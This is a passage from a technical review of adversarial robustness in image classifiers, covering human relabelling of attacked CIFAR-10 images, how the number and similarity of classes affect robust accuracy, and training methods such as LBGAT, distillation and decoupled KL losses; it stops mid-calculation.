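Counting successful attacks is a fair test only if a person would still give the attacked picture its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified, including those it got wrong only after the attack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as high or low. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

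The estimate that people would score 90.46% on all 10,000 attacked images assumes that they would get all the other 7,371 right. It implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. The paper reports that their average accuracy was 25% higher on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the clean images right, and roughly 3 of the 9.5 points missing from the human score are unrelated to the attack, because some of these pictures were hard to recognise or wrongly labelled to begin with.

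Bartoldson and his co-authors also classed each attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, one of which was GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. In the rest, no object was clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

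The share of CIFAR-10 images that lose their label is probably between 7% and 10%, but this estimate is quite uncertain. The labellers were few and knew the purpose of the study. The attack was also designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might change more labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on handwritten digits that was designed to change the true label. When the attack limited how many pixels could change, rather than how much each could change, at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits.

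For CIFAR-100, the evidence is anecdotal because it comes from only two attacked images, both picked for a lecture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the audience saw these images with a short list of possible classes. Most people mistook the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. In each case, the two classes belong to the same CIFAR-100 superclass.

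CIFAR-100 probably has more lost labels, though this is an inference and not a measurement. Suppose a picture of an oak and a picture of a maple differ by no more than 16 steps in any colour value. The picture halfway between them is within 8 steps of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it. However it is trained, a classifier must give the halfway picture a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two trees. Two actual photographs will seldom be so close, but the same problem arises whenever the visible difference between two classes depends on faint details. Ships and frogs differ in much more than faint details, but at 32×32 pixels the shape of a leaf may come down to a few slightly darker pixels, which a change of 8 steps could hide.

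Wrong labels in the test set would further lower the maximum achievable robust accuracy, and clean accuracy too, because a network that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is still marked wrong. One ensemble on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard matches 85.21% of the labels on unmodified images, so label errors are unlikely to affect more than about 15% of the test set, unless the ensemble has learned to repeat them. Label errors also contribute mostly to the part of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that exists before any attack.

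A lower ceiling is unlikely to explain the whole gap in robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard reaches 81% of the estimated human score (73.71 out of 90.46). For the best CIFAR-100 network to reach the same share, the human score would have to be about 52%, meaning people would mislabel almost half of the attacked images. That seems far too many, even though CIFAR-100 includes five kinds of tree. A human study on CIFAR-100 could settle this if it also tested people on clean images, because many people would struggle to tell an oak from a maple at this resolution even without an attack.

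## Does a larger number of classes by itself make a classifier less robust?

A larger number of classes probably does make a classifier less robust by itself, but the direct evidence for adversarial training comes from one study, which tested at most ten classes. The best evidence for 100 or more classes comes from a different kind of robust training, and learning theory hasn't settled the question.

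### Counting the boundaries

A classifier with K classes can misclassify an image in K − 1 ways. Each wrong class has a boundary where its score equals that of the correct class. An image is robust only if all K − 1 boundaries lie outside the perturbation budget, so robustness depends on the distance to the nearest one. If the other scores stay the same, an additional class can add a boundary within the budget but can't move the existing ones further away.

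The same effect appears in reverse when the list of labels gets shorter. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports that networks trained on many classes became more accurate and more robust when they had to choose among only some of those classes at test time. (Robustness in that work means accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, not accuracy under attack.)

A toy calculation illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a network labels every unmodified image correctly, and an attack aimed at any one wrong class fails 99% of the time. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the share of images that withstand all of them is 0.99^(K−1), where K is the number of classes. This share is about 91% for 10 classes, 37% for 100 and 14% for 200.

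Real attacks toward different wrong classes are not independent and tend to succeed on the same images. A blurred or unusual picture is often close to several boundaries, and any perturbation that lowers the correct class's score makes it easier to make the classifier choose any of the wrong classes. Robust accuracy is therefore higher than the formula predicts. If the same 1% of images were vulnerable to every wrong class, robust accuracy would be 99% regardless of the number of classes.

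The formula predicts much less robustness on CIFAR-100 than published scores show. The best networks of Wang and colleagues keep 76% of their correct answers under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. If attacks were independent, 76% would mean that each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 has about a 3% chance of success. With the same chance for each of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100, the networks would keep only 5% of their correct answers. Besides the overlap, many of the extra classes probably pose little threat to a given image because they look nothing like it.

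The counting argument also holds the scores fixed, but in practice researchers train a new network for each set of classes. More labels give the network more information about each image, which might help it. But the network must also keep more boundaries away from the training images, which might make training harder. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Relabelling the same images

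In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) changed the number of labels without changing the images. They trained each network on the whole CIFAR-10 training set. For example, one network classified images as "dog" or "other", another as "dog", "cat" or "other", and so on up to all ten classes.

All the networks were tested only on whether an image showed a dog. An attack counted only if it changed the prediction from dog to something else, or from something else to dog. Changing a prediction from cat to truck did not count, even for networks that had learned both labels. The comparison therefore excludes the extra errors that additional labels make possible and measures only the effect of training with those labels.

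The networks were ResNet-18s, trained with ten-step PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each colour value. Some classes are harder than others, so Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random orders of the classes. On average, robust accuracy fell as they added labels. Networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with six, but six and ten labels gave similar results. When they trained the networks without attacks, accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly with the number of labels, so more detailed labels seem to help ordinary training but harm adversarial training.

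An imbalance in the labels may explain part of this result. With two labels, 90% of the images are "other", so a network that always answered "other" would be correct on about 90% of a test set balanced across the original classes, under any attack. Favouring that answer is therefore an easy way for a network to become robust. The share of "other" falls to 70% with four labels, 50% with six and 10% with ten, so favouring it helps less as the number of labels grows. Qian and colleagues balanced the training batches in a later experiment, but they don't mention doing so in this one.

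Even without this problem, we could infer little about CIFAR-100 from the experiment. If the curve stays as flat as it is between six and ten labels, a hundred labels would harm training little more than ten do, but the curve could also start falling again.

### Adding classes and their images

Other researchers started with a few classes and added more, together with their images. Adding classes this way also changes the amount of data, because either the total number of images grows or the number per class falls.

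Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine networks on MNIST, beginning with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time. In one series they used all available images of each digit. In the other they kept the total at 10,000 images, so each digit had 5,000 when there were two classes and 1,000 when there were ten. In both series, robustness fell as the number of digits increased.

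The series with all available images is better evidence about the number of classes, because having fewer images per class could itself lower robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, also kept all the images of each class in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They scored each network only on images it had classified correctly before the attack, so that a drop in clean accuracy would not count as a drop in robustness. Robustness tended to fall on all three datasets as they added classes, though they acknowledge some random variation. They added the classes in label order. On CIFAR-10, this meant starting with airplanes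 and automobiles and then adding birds, cats, deer and dogs, so the classes became more alike as their number grew.

Neither group used adversarial training, and ordinary networks have almost no adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues chose a weak one-step attack because a strong one might have eliminated the differences. These experiments therefore measure how quickly networks with little robustness fail under attack. The number of classes may affect this differently than it affects the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

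The only large experiment uses certified training. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*) built networks whose scores can change only by a known maximum for a perturbation of a given length. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that maximum, no perturbation of that length or less can make the network misclassify the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a guarantee.

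Hu and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained networks on the first 100, the first 200 and so on, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. From 100 to 1,000 classes, an ordinary network's accuracy fell by 10% (apparently percentage points), while the certified network's clean and certified accuracy each fell by 30%. Each class kept all its images, so the total grew about tenfold, and a shortage of images can't explain the drop.

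Clean and certified accuracy fell by the same number of percentage points, so the absolute gap between them did not widen. Most of the loss seems to come from the difficulty of recognising unmodified images under robust training. In the earlier comparison, a large part of the accuracy gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also existed before any attack.

How far this carries over to PGD training is uncertain, because certified training restricts the network more severely and its guarantees don't cover every image that is robust. Random subsets also don't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity. A thousand classes include many more dog breeds than a hundred from the same pool, so the typical image more closely resembles images from another class.

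| Experiment | Classes | Training | What stayed fixed | Result with more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 to 10 labels | Adversarial | All images | Less robust, mostly up to 6 labels |
| Sun and colleagues, three datasets | Up to 10 | Ordinary | Images per class | Less robust, with random variation |
| Li and colleagues, MNIST | 2 to 10 | Ordinary | Images per class | Less robust |
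| Li and colleagues, MNIST | 2 to 10 | Ordinary | Total images | Less robust |
| Hu and colleagues, ImageNet | 100 to 1,000 | Certified | Images per class | 30% lower certified accuracy |

No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to vary the number of classes under adversarial training on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Some recent work comes close. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) varies CIFAR-100 from 20 to 100 classes, but it tests a detector that flags adversarial examples, not a robust classifier. The detector caught more than 98% of adversarial examples whatever the number of classes. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes robust networks for 100 ImageNet classes, trained the same way as its networks for all of ImageNet, but it studies how much different networks agree.

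Comparisons between whole datasets give mixed results. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), the SimBA attack needed larger perturbations on datasets with fewer classes. Two other attacks needed much smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has more classes but also larger images.

### Why more classes might disrupt training

Hu and colleagues also looked at training, starting with a loss that lowers the score of only the highest-scoring wrong class for each image. Once that score drops, another wrong class becomes the highest, and the next update may undo the last, which they compare to whack-a-mole.

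In the first 100 epochs, the strongest wrong class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

Their remedy is a loss that pushes back all the wrong classes together. For each wrong class i, it raises the score by the most that an attacker could add to it relative to the correct class:

−log [ exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i · L_i) ]

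Here f_y is the score of the correct class and f_i the score of class i. L_i is the most that f_i can rise relative to f_y per unit of perturbation, and it is zero for the correct class. The radius ε_i starts near zero for images that the network misclassifies and grows up to the full budget as the network improves, so training focuses on correct classification before a wide margin.

If changing targets harm training, the new loss should help more when there are more classes. On the group's own architecture, it raised certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 or 1.5 on TinyImageNet (the paper gives both figures). On a plain convolutional network, the gains were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, so they did not rise steadily with the number of classes. The new loss also lowered the first architecture's clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on TinyImageNet. The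 explanation is plausible, but the new loss recovers very little of the difference between datasets.

PGD training might have the same problem, since an attacked image usually moves towards one wrong class at a time. Hu and colleagues measured this problem only for certified training.

### A separate network for each class

If networks with two labels are more robust, one could build a ten-class classifier out of ten of them. Qian and colleagues did this with an ensemble called ROBIN. Each network learns to recognise one class against all the others, and the ensemble picks the class whose network gives the highest score. They trained each network separately with PGD, using equal numbers of positive and negative images in each batch.

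An attacker must raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's to fool the ensemble, which may take a large change to one network's score or smaller changes to two. Qian and colleagues found that the most effective perturbations for different networks point in nearly unrelated directions, so a perturbation that works well on one network has little effect on another. Attacking all ten networks together fooled the ensemble on 3,641 of the 10,000 test images, only 378 more than attacking one network at a time.

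They compared the ensemble with a single ten-class network of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget 0.5, and the robust scores come from 20 steps of PGD:

| Architecture and norm | Clean, single network | Clean, ensemble | Robust, single network | Robust, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, ℓ∞ | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |
| Small CNN, ℓ2 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
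| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |

The small network gained up to 8 points, but the ResNets gained only 0.8 to 2.2. With the TRADES loss and the ℓ∞ budget, a ResNet-18 ensemble gained 2 points of robust accuracy and lost 4 points of clean accuracy. That is a poor tradeoff, because raising β in a single network can increase robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

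The ensemble also has ten times as many weights as the single network. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone adds little robustness, since their ResNet-50 is hardly more robust than their ResNet-18. They don't report the robust accuracy of ten ordinary ten-class networks voting together, which would have been a better control.

Gains this small also need a stronger test than the ensemble received. Qian and colleagues adapted their attacks to the ensemble's structure, which was careful work for the time, but they tested it only with PGD at 10 or 20 steps and one other standard attack. AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year, could easily eliminate an advantage of one or two points.

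On CIFAR-100 the method would need 100 networks, and training them with ten-step PGD would take about as much compute as training 1,100 networks without adversarial examples. Each network would have 500 positive images and 49,500 negative ones, so balanced batches would include each positive image 99 times as often as each negative one. This repetition would raise the risk that the network memorises the positives. Qian and colleagues did not test the ensemble on CIFAR-100.

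Other ways of splitting up the task did worse on CIFAR-10. Using one network for each pair of classes greatly reduced clean accuracy, and with 100 classes it would take 4,950 networks. A two-stage classifier first separated animals from objects, then chose a class within that group. It was less robust than a single network because the attacker could break whichever stage was weaker.

### Generalization bounds and the number of classes

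Learning theory approaches the question through generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a classifier can do on new images than on its training images. Many of them use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random noise:

R = (1/n) · E_σ [ max_h Σ_i σ_i · h(x_i, y_i) ]

Here n is the number of training images and each σ_i is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. The function h gives a classifier's loss on an image, and the maximum is reached by the classifier whose losses best match the coin tosses. In the adversarial version, h is the worst loss within the perturbation budget. With probability 1 − δ, the robust error on new images is at most the robust error on the training images, counting narrowly correct classifications as errors, plus 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is below 0.02, so the bound on the gap between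 the two errors depends almost entirely on R.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derived bounds for linear classifiers with K classes. Without an attacker, their complexity term carries a factor of K. With an attacker, it includes the term

(2W/γ) · ε · K^1.5 · d^(1/q) / √n

where W limits the size of the weights for each class, γ is the required margin between the correct class and the runner-up, d is the number of input values and q depends on how one measures the weights. Going from 10 to 100 classes multiplies this term by about 32 if the total number of images stays the same. If the number of images per class stays the same, n grows tenfold as well, and the factor is 10.

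Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. At ε = 0 there is no attacker, so the adversarial bound should match the ordinary one. But with 100 equally large classes and weights measured by their Euclidean length, it is still roughly five times as large. Yin and colleagues' bound for networks with one hidden layer, which uses a substitute for the true adversarial loss, contains the number of classes K only inside a logarithm.

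Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, use the covering number, which is the number of representative networks needed to approximate every network in the family. This avoids adding up the classes one by one. The covering number is difficult to work out here because the worst perturbation of an image differs from network to network, so two networks have no common input on which to compare them.

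They solve this with a short argument. Suppose network A has a higher worst-case loss on an image than network B, and let x* be the perturbed image that is worst for A. B's loss on x* is at most B's worst-case loss, so the difference between the two worst-case losses is at most the difference between the networks' losses on x*. Both of these losses are on the same input, so the rest of the proof can work with the weights.

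The resulting bound has no separate factor of K, the number of classes, but Xiao and colleagues warn that it still depends on K through the size of the last layer and the limit on its weights. In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, going from 10 to 100 classes raises the part of the bound that depends on size by only about 1%. The limit on the weights has a larger effect. If the weights for each class have the same length, the norm of the whole layer grows with √K, so the same increase in classes roughly triples the bound.

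The same change from 10 to 100 classes multiplies one complexity bound by up to 32 and another by about three. The bounds cover different families of classifiers, but the gap may also come from differences in the proofs, and a larger bound doesn't mean that the error is larger. For the example network, trained on 50,000 images, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is in the hundreds even under favourable assumptions. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit this network's error.

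*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gives a bound on the number of examples needed for two-class problems that grows with k log k. Here k is the number of perturbations available to the attacker for each input, not the number of classes, which the paper calls l. With ε = 8/255 and whole-number colour values, a 32×32 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, so the bound is of little use for attacks on pixels.

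Proving that more classes necessarily make robust learning harder would require a lower bound that grows with the number of classes, K. Yin et al. and Xiao et al. prove lower bounds on adversarial complexity, but only for two-class classifiers.

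## Do similar classes cause the errors, and can training allow for them?

Networks under attack confuse similar classes far more often than dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, however, the predicted class belongs to a different superclass in about 60% of errors, so confusion between the most closely related classes explains only some of them. Training methods that use the relations between classes have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most about 2.5 percentage points over a matched baseline.

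### How robustness differs between classes

All CIFAR-10 classes have the same number of training images and the same number of wrong classes to be confused with, so neither number can explain why some classes are more robust than others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained networks on six datasets and measured the robust accuracy of each class. The best and worst classes were up to 40 or 50 percentage points apart on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets. The gap reached 80 points on ImageNet, and was 6 points even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, so the full range is probably wider.

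These are their CIFAR-10 results for the training method of Mądry and colleagues, under a PGD attack:

| Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Ship | Horse | Frog | Bird | Dog | Deer | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6% | 66.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 39.1% | 38.6% | 36.7% | 25.3% |

Each of the four vehicle classes is more robust than any of the six animal classes. The vehicles average 66% and the animals 43%. Tian and colleagues tested four training methods against five attacks, and in all 20 combinations automobile was the most robust class and cat the least.

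The pattern of errors suggests that similarity between classes is a cause. When a network under attack often mistakes one class for another, it usually makes the reverse mistake often too, and the two classes tend to look alike. Examples are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and the digits 6 and 8 in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In STL-10, whose classes are much like those of CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made a network mistake a dog for a truck. Some of the similarity may come from the background, since Tian and colleagues made the least robust class more robust by changing only the background of its images.

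Similarity probably doesn't explain all the errors. Cats may also be hard to recognise because they vary so much in pose and colour. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), cat is the weakest class on unmodified images as well, and deer loses the most accuracy under attack. Retraining a network without the dog images would show how much of its low accuracy on cats comes from their similarity to dogs.

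Weak attacks can understate some of the difference in robustness between classes. Tian and colleagues changed PGD by multiplying the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which makes the network's probabilities more extreme. Against a network trained with MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, this change lowered overall robust accuracy from 58.2% to 54.3%. Accuracy fell by 9 points on cats and 10 on deer, but by only 1 on automobiles. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, overall accuracy fell by just 0.3 points, so ordinary PGD had already measured its weak classes fairly well.

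### The worst class on CIFAR-100

Adversarial training makes accuracy less equal across CIFAR-10 classes. A WRN-34-10 trained with PGD classified 86.1% of unmodified images correctly on average and 69.7% in its worst class. Under AutoAttack, average accuracy was 52.5% and worst-class accuracy was 24.4%.

FAAL (fairness-aware adversarial learning), the method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the classes that are doing badly. After attacking a batch, it measures for each class how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the correct one. It then looks for the class weights that make the total as bad as possible, while keeping the weights within a set distance of equal. The network trains on the batch with those weights. CFA and WAT, two earlier methods, also treat classes differently, but they adjust their settings once per epoch. With the TRADES loss and small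 ResNets, the AutoAttack results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst class | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.05% | 20.7% | 23.57% | 1% |
| CFA | 50.10% | 26.5% | 24.56% | 2% |
| WAT | 46.16% | 30.7% | 22.89% | 3% |
| FAAL | 48.48% | 33.6% | 23.57% | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, FAAL raised the worst class's accuracy by 13 points and lowered the average by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 100 test images, so the worst class's improvement from 1% to 3% amounts to two images. A class with a true robust accuracy of 3% would score 1% or less about a fifth of the time by chance. The lowest score among 100 classes is also likely to be lower than the lowest among ten, even if the classes vary equally, so the worst-class columns aren't directly comparable across datasets.

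FAAL may also have less information about each class on CIFAR-100, because it evaluates each class using only the current batch. A batch of 128 images, a common size, contains about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class but only one or two from each CIFAR-100 class. The researchers also kept the weights much closer to equal on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, most of the variation in error rates between classes exists before adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error rate of every class for a ResNet-50. On unmodified images, the standard deviation of these rates was 15.7 points for the ordinary network and 17.8 after adversarial training. They also added outputs to the network for how an image was altered. In training, an altered picture of a dog gets a target of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for the alteration.

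With these labels, the average error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation across classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points, so the method did little to narrow the gaps between classes under attack. The fall in average error is also hard to believe. It implies that the attack overturned only 8 of every 100 correct answers, with 1,000 classes and a perturbation budget almost twice the usual one for ImageNet. By comparison, AutoAttack overturns 24 of every 100 for the best CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues. Amerehi and Healy report no AutoAttack result, and the extra outputs may have made PGD less effective.

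### Errors that cross a superclass boundary

Robust accuracy counts every error equally, although mistaking a pine for an oak matters less than mistaking a pedestrian for a car. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a hierarchical adversarial example as a correctly classified image that a perturbation within the budget causes the network to assign to a different superclass. Changing the prediction from pine to truck counts, but changing it from pine to oak doesn't, because both are trees.

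They also counted how many errors stay inside the correct superclass. For CIFAR-10 they used two superclasses, animals and vehicles. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean errors | CIFAR-10, errors under attack | CIFAR-100, clean errors | CIFAR-100, errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 80% | 34% | 37% |
| PGD | 84% | 76% | 36% | 39% |
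| TRADES | 77% | 77% | 35% | 38% |

If a CIFAR-100 network picked its wrong answers at random, 4% of them would fall in the true class's superclass, which contains four of the 99 wrong classes. The actual share is more than nine times as high, so each class in that superclass receives on average about 15 times as many errors as each class outside it.

Even so, in more than 60% of the errors under attack, the predicted class is in a different superclass from the true one. Some of these errors are also confusions between things that look alike, because the superclasses group classes by meaning more than by appearance. Buses and streetcars, for instance, are in different superclasses. The superclass figures therefore understate the role of visual similarity.

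These shares give a rough estimate of how many points networks lose to such errors. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench fails on about 57 of every 100 attacked images. If 38% of its errors also stay inside the superclass, counting those as correct would raise its score by 22 points, from 42.7% to about 65%, which is still 9 points below the best CIFAR-10 score. Better training would recover much less than 22 points, because PGD stops searching once it finds an easy error. If PGD could no longer change a network's answer from maple to oak, it might still change it from maple to another class.

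The table also shows that when a model misclassifies a CIFAR-100 image, the wrong class belongs to the correct superclass almost as often for unmodified images as for attacked ones. Similar classes are thus a problem for recognition in general, and attacks seem to cause more mistakes of the same kind.

An attacker can deliberately make a network assign an image to the wrong superclass. Ma and colleagues' hierarchical attack runs targeted PGD towards each class outside the correct superclass in turn, up to 95 attacks per CIFAR-100 image, and stops at the first success. Ordinary PGD doesn't search in this way, so testing with it overstates how well a network resists hierarchical attacks.

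Ma and colleagues' defence uses one network to predict the superclass and a separate network for each superclass to predict the class within it. The probability of a class is the product of the two networks' probabilities, so if the first network gives "tree" 0.8 and the tree network gives "oak" 0.6, the probability of oak is 0.48. They report that this significantly improves resistance to hierarchical attacks on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, the superclass network has 2,500 training images per category instead of 500, but each of the 20 specialised networks has only 2,500 in total. The design suits a user who cares mainly about superclass errors. It may not improve ordinary robust accuracy, since the similar two-stage classifier that Qian and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 was less robust than a single network.

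### Learning from a clean network

The usual label for a photograph of a dog is 1 for "dog" and 0 for every other class, so it contains no information about whether a dog looks more like a cat or a truck. A network trained on unmodified images learns these similarities well, and several methods transfer them to a robust network.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train a clean network and a robust network side by side. Their method, LBGAT, repeats these steps for each batch:

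1. PGD attacks the images to produce x′ from each image x.
2. The clean network computes its logits c_j for the unmodified image x, one for each class j.
3. The robust network computes its logits r_j for the attacked image x′.
4. Both networks update their weights to reduce one shared loss:

(1/K) Σ_j [r_j(x′) − c_j(x)]² + CE(c(x), y)

K is the number of classes, and CE is the cross-entropy between the clean network's answer and the correct label y. The first term pulls the two sets of logits together, and the second keeps the clean network accurate. The robust network has no cross-entropy term of its own, so it learns the correct answers by imitating the clean network.

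Suppose the clean network's logits for a dog photograph are 4 for dog, 3 for cat and −3 for truck. Given the attacked photograph, one robust network outputs the same logits, and another outputs 4 for dog, −3 for cat and 3 for truck. Both assign "dog" a probability of 73%, so ordinary cross-entropy gives them the same loss, 0.31. The first term of the LBGAT loss is 0 for the first network but (0² + 6² + 6²)/3 = 24 for the second, because its logits for cat and truck are swapped.

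LBGAT can also replace the clean-image term in TRADES while keeping the TRADES penalty for changing the prediction under attack. Cui and colleagues compared the versions on a WRN-34-10, with a budget of 0.031, or just under 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT alone | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
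| LBGAT with the TRADES penalty | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

LBGAT's clean network helps much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, LBGAT matches the robustness of TRADES on both datasets and adds 13.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only 3.3 on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, it gains 2.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy rises on CIFAR-100 and falls on CIFAR-10.

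On TinyImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, LBGAT with the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 13.5% to 16.4%. The real improvement in robustness is probably smaller, because in the same comparison on CIFAR-100 the gain was 4.6 points under PGD but only 2.5 under AutoAttack.

These gains may not come from class relations alone. Imitating another network's logits also keeps a network from becoming extremely confident, which could help even if the logits held no information about similar classes. Cui and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that giving the robust network its own cross-entropy term lowered its accuracy under PGD from 57.6% to 55.5%, but we would expect that under either explanation. A better test would be to shuffle the clean network's logits among the wrong classes, which would keep the moderate confidence but remove the information about which classes are alike.

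### Soft labels and distillation

LBGAT is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The teacher's probabilities serve as soft labels, which divide the target among several classes. In adversarially robust distillation, the teacher is usually a large robust network and the student a smaller one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes its loss, which in simplified notation is:

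(1 − α) · CE(student(x), y) + α · τ² · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′))

The student learns the correct label from the unmodified image x. It also learns to give the attacked image x′ the same probabilities that the teacher gives x. The weight α sets the balance between these two goals. The temperature τ divides the logits before the networks turn them into probabilities. For the dog photograph, whose logits are 4, 3 and −3, a temperature of 1 gives 73% dog, 27% cat and 0.1% truck. A temperature of 4 gives 51%, 40% and 9%, so the student learns more from the ranking of the wrong classes.

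A network can also produce soft labels for itself. *Soften to Defend* (2024) mixes the correct label with the network's own prediction:

new label = (1 − α) · correct label + α · prediction

With α = 0.3 and the same dog photograph, the new label is 92% dog, 8% cat and almost 0% truck. Ordinary label smoothing would split the remaining 8% equally between cat and truck. Labels the network makes itself don't require a teacher, but they reinforce any wrong relation between classes that it has learned.

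Distillation doesn't seem to add much to other improvements. *Robust Alignment* lists results for PreActResNet-18 networks trained with weight averaging, which combines the weights from different points in training. The network without distillation scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10 and 25.83% on CIFAR-100, and one with distillation scored 49.82% and 25.66%. The figures may come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but they show no advantage from distillation on CIFAR-100.

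### Class averages in the KL loss

Cui, working with a different group, showed that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty in TRADES does two separate jobs. In Cui, Tian and colleagues' *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), the equivalent DKL loss is:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k w_jk · [(z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k)]² − Σ_j p_j · log p′_j

Here z_j and p_j are the logit and probability of class j for the clean image, and z′_j and p′_j are those for the attacked one. For each pair of classes, the first part penalises any change in the difference between their logits. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean prediction as a soft label. DKL gives the same gradients as the KL loss if training holds the weights w_jk fixed, lets the first part change only the clean logits and lets the second change only the attacked ones.

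The weight of each pair of classes is w_jk = p_j · p_k, the product of the probabilities the network assigns to them, so pairs with high probabilities matter most. This goes wrong when the probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the network assigns an unusual dog photograph 10% dog, 10% cat and 80% truck. The dog–cat pair then has a weight of 0.01 and the dog–truck pair has 0.08, although dogs are much more likely to be confused with cats than with trucks.

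The improved version, IKL, replaces the prediction for the single image with the average prediction for all training images of its class. If the average for dogs is 60% dog, 35% cat and 5% truck, dog–cat gets a weight of 0.21 and dog–truck gets 0.03. Now suppose the attack reduces the lead of dog over cat by 2 and the lead of dog over truck by 1. This changes the difference between cat and truck by 1. The first part of the loss is:

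- With the single image's weights, ½ · (0.01 · 2² + 0.08 · 1² + 0.08 · 1²) = 0.10, of which the dog–cat pair contributes 20%.
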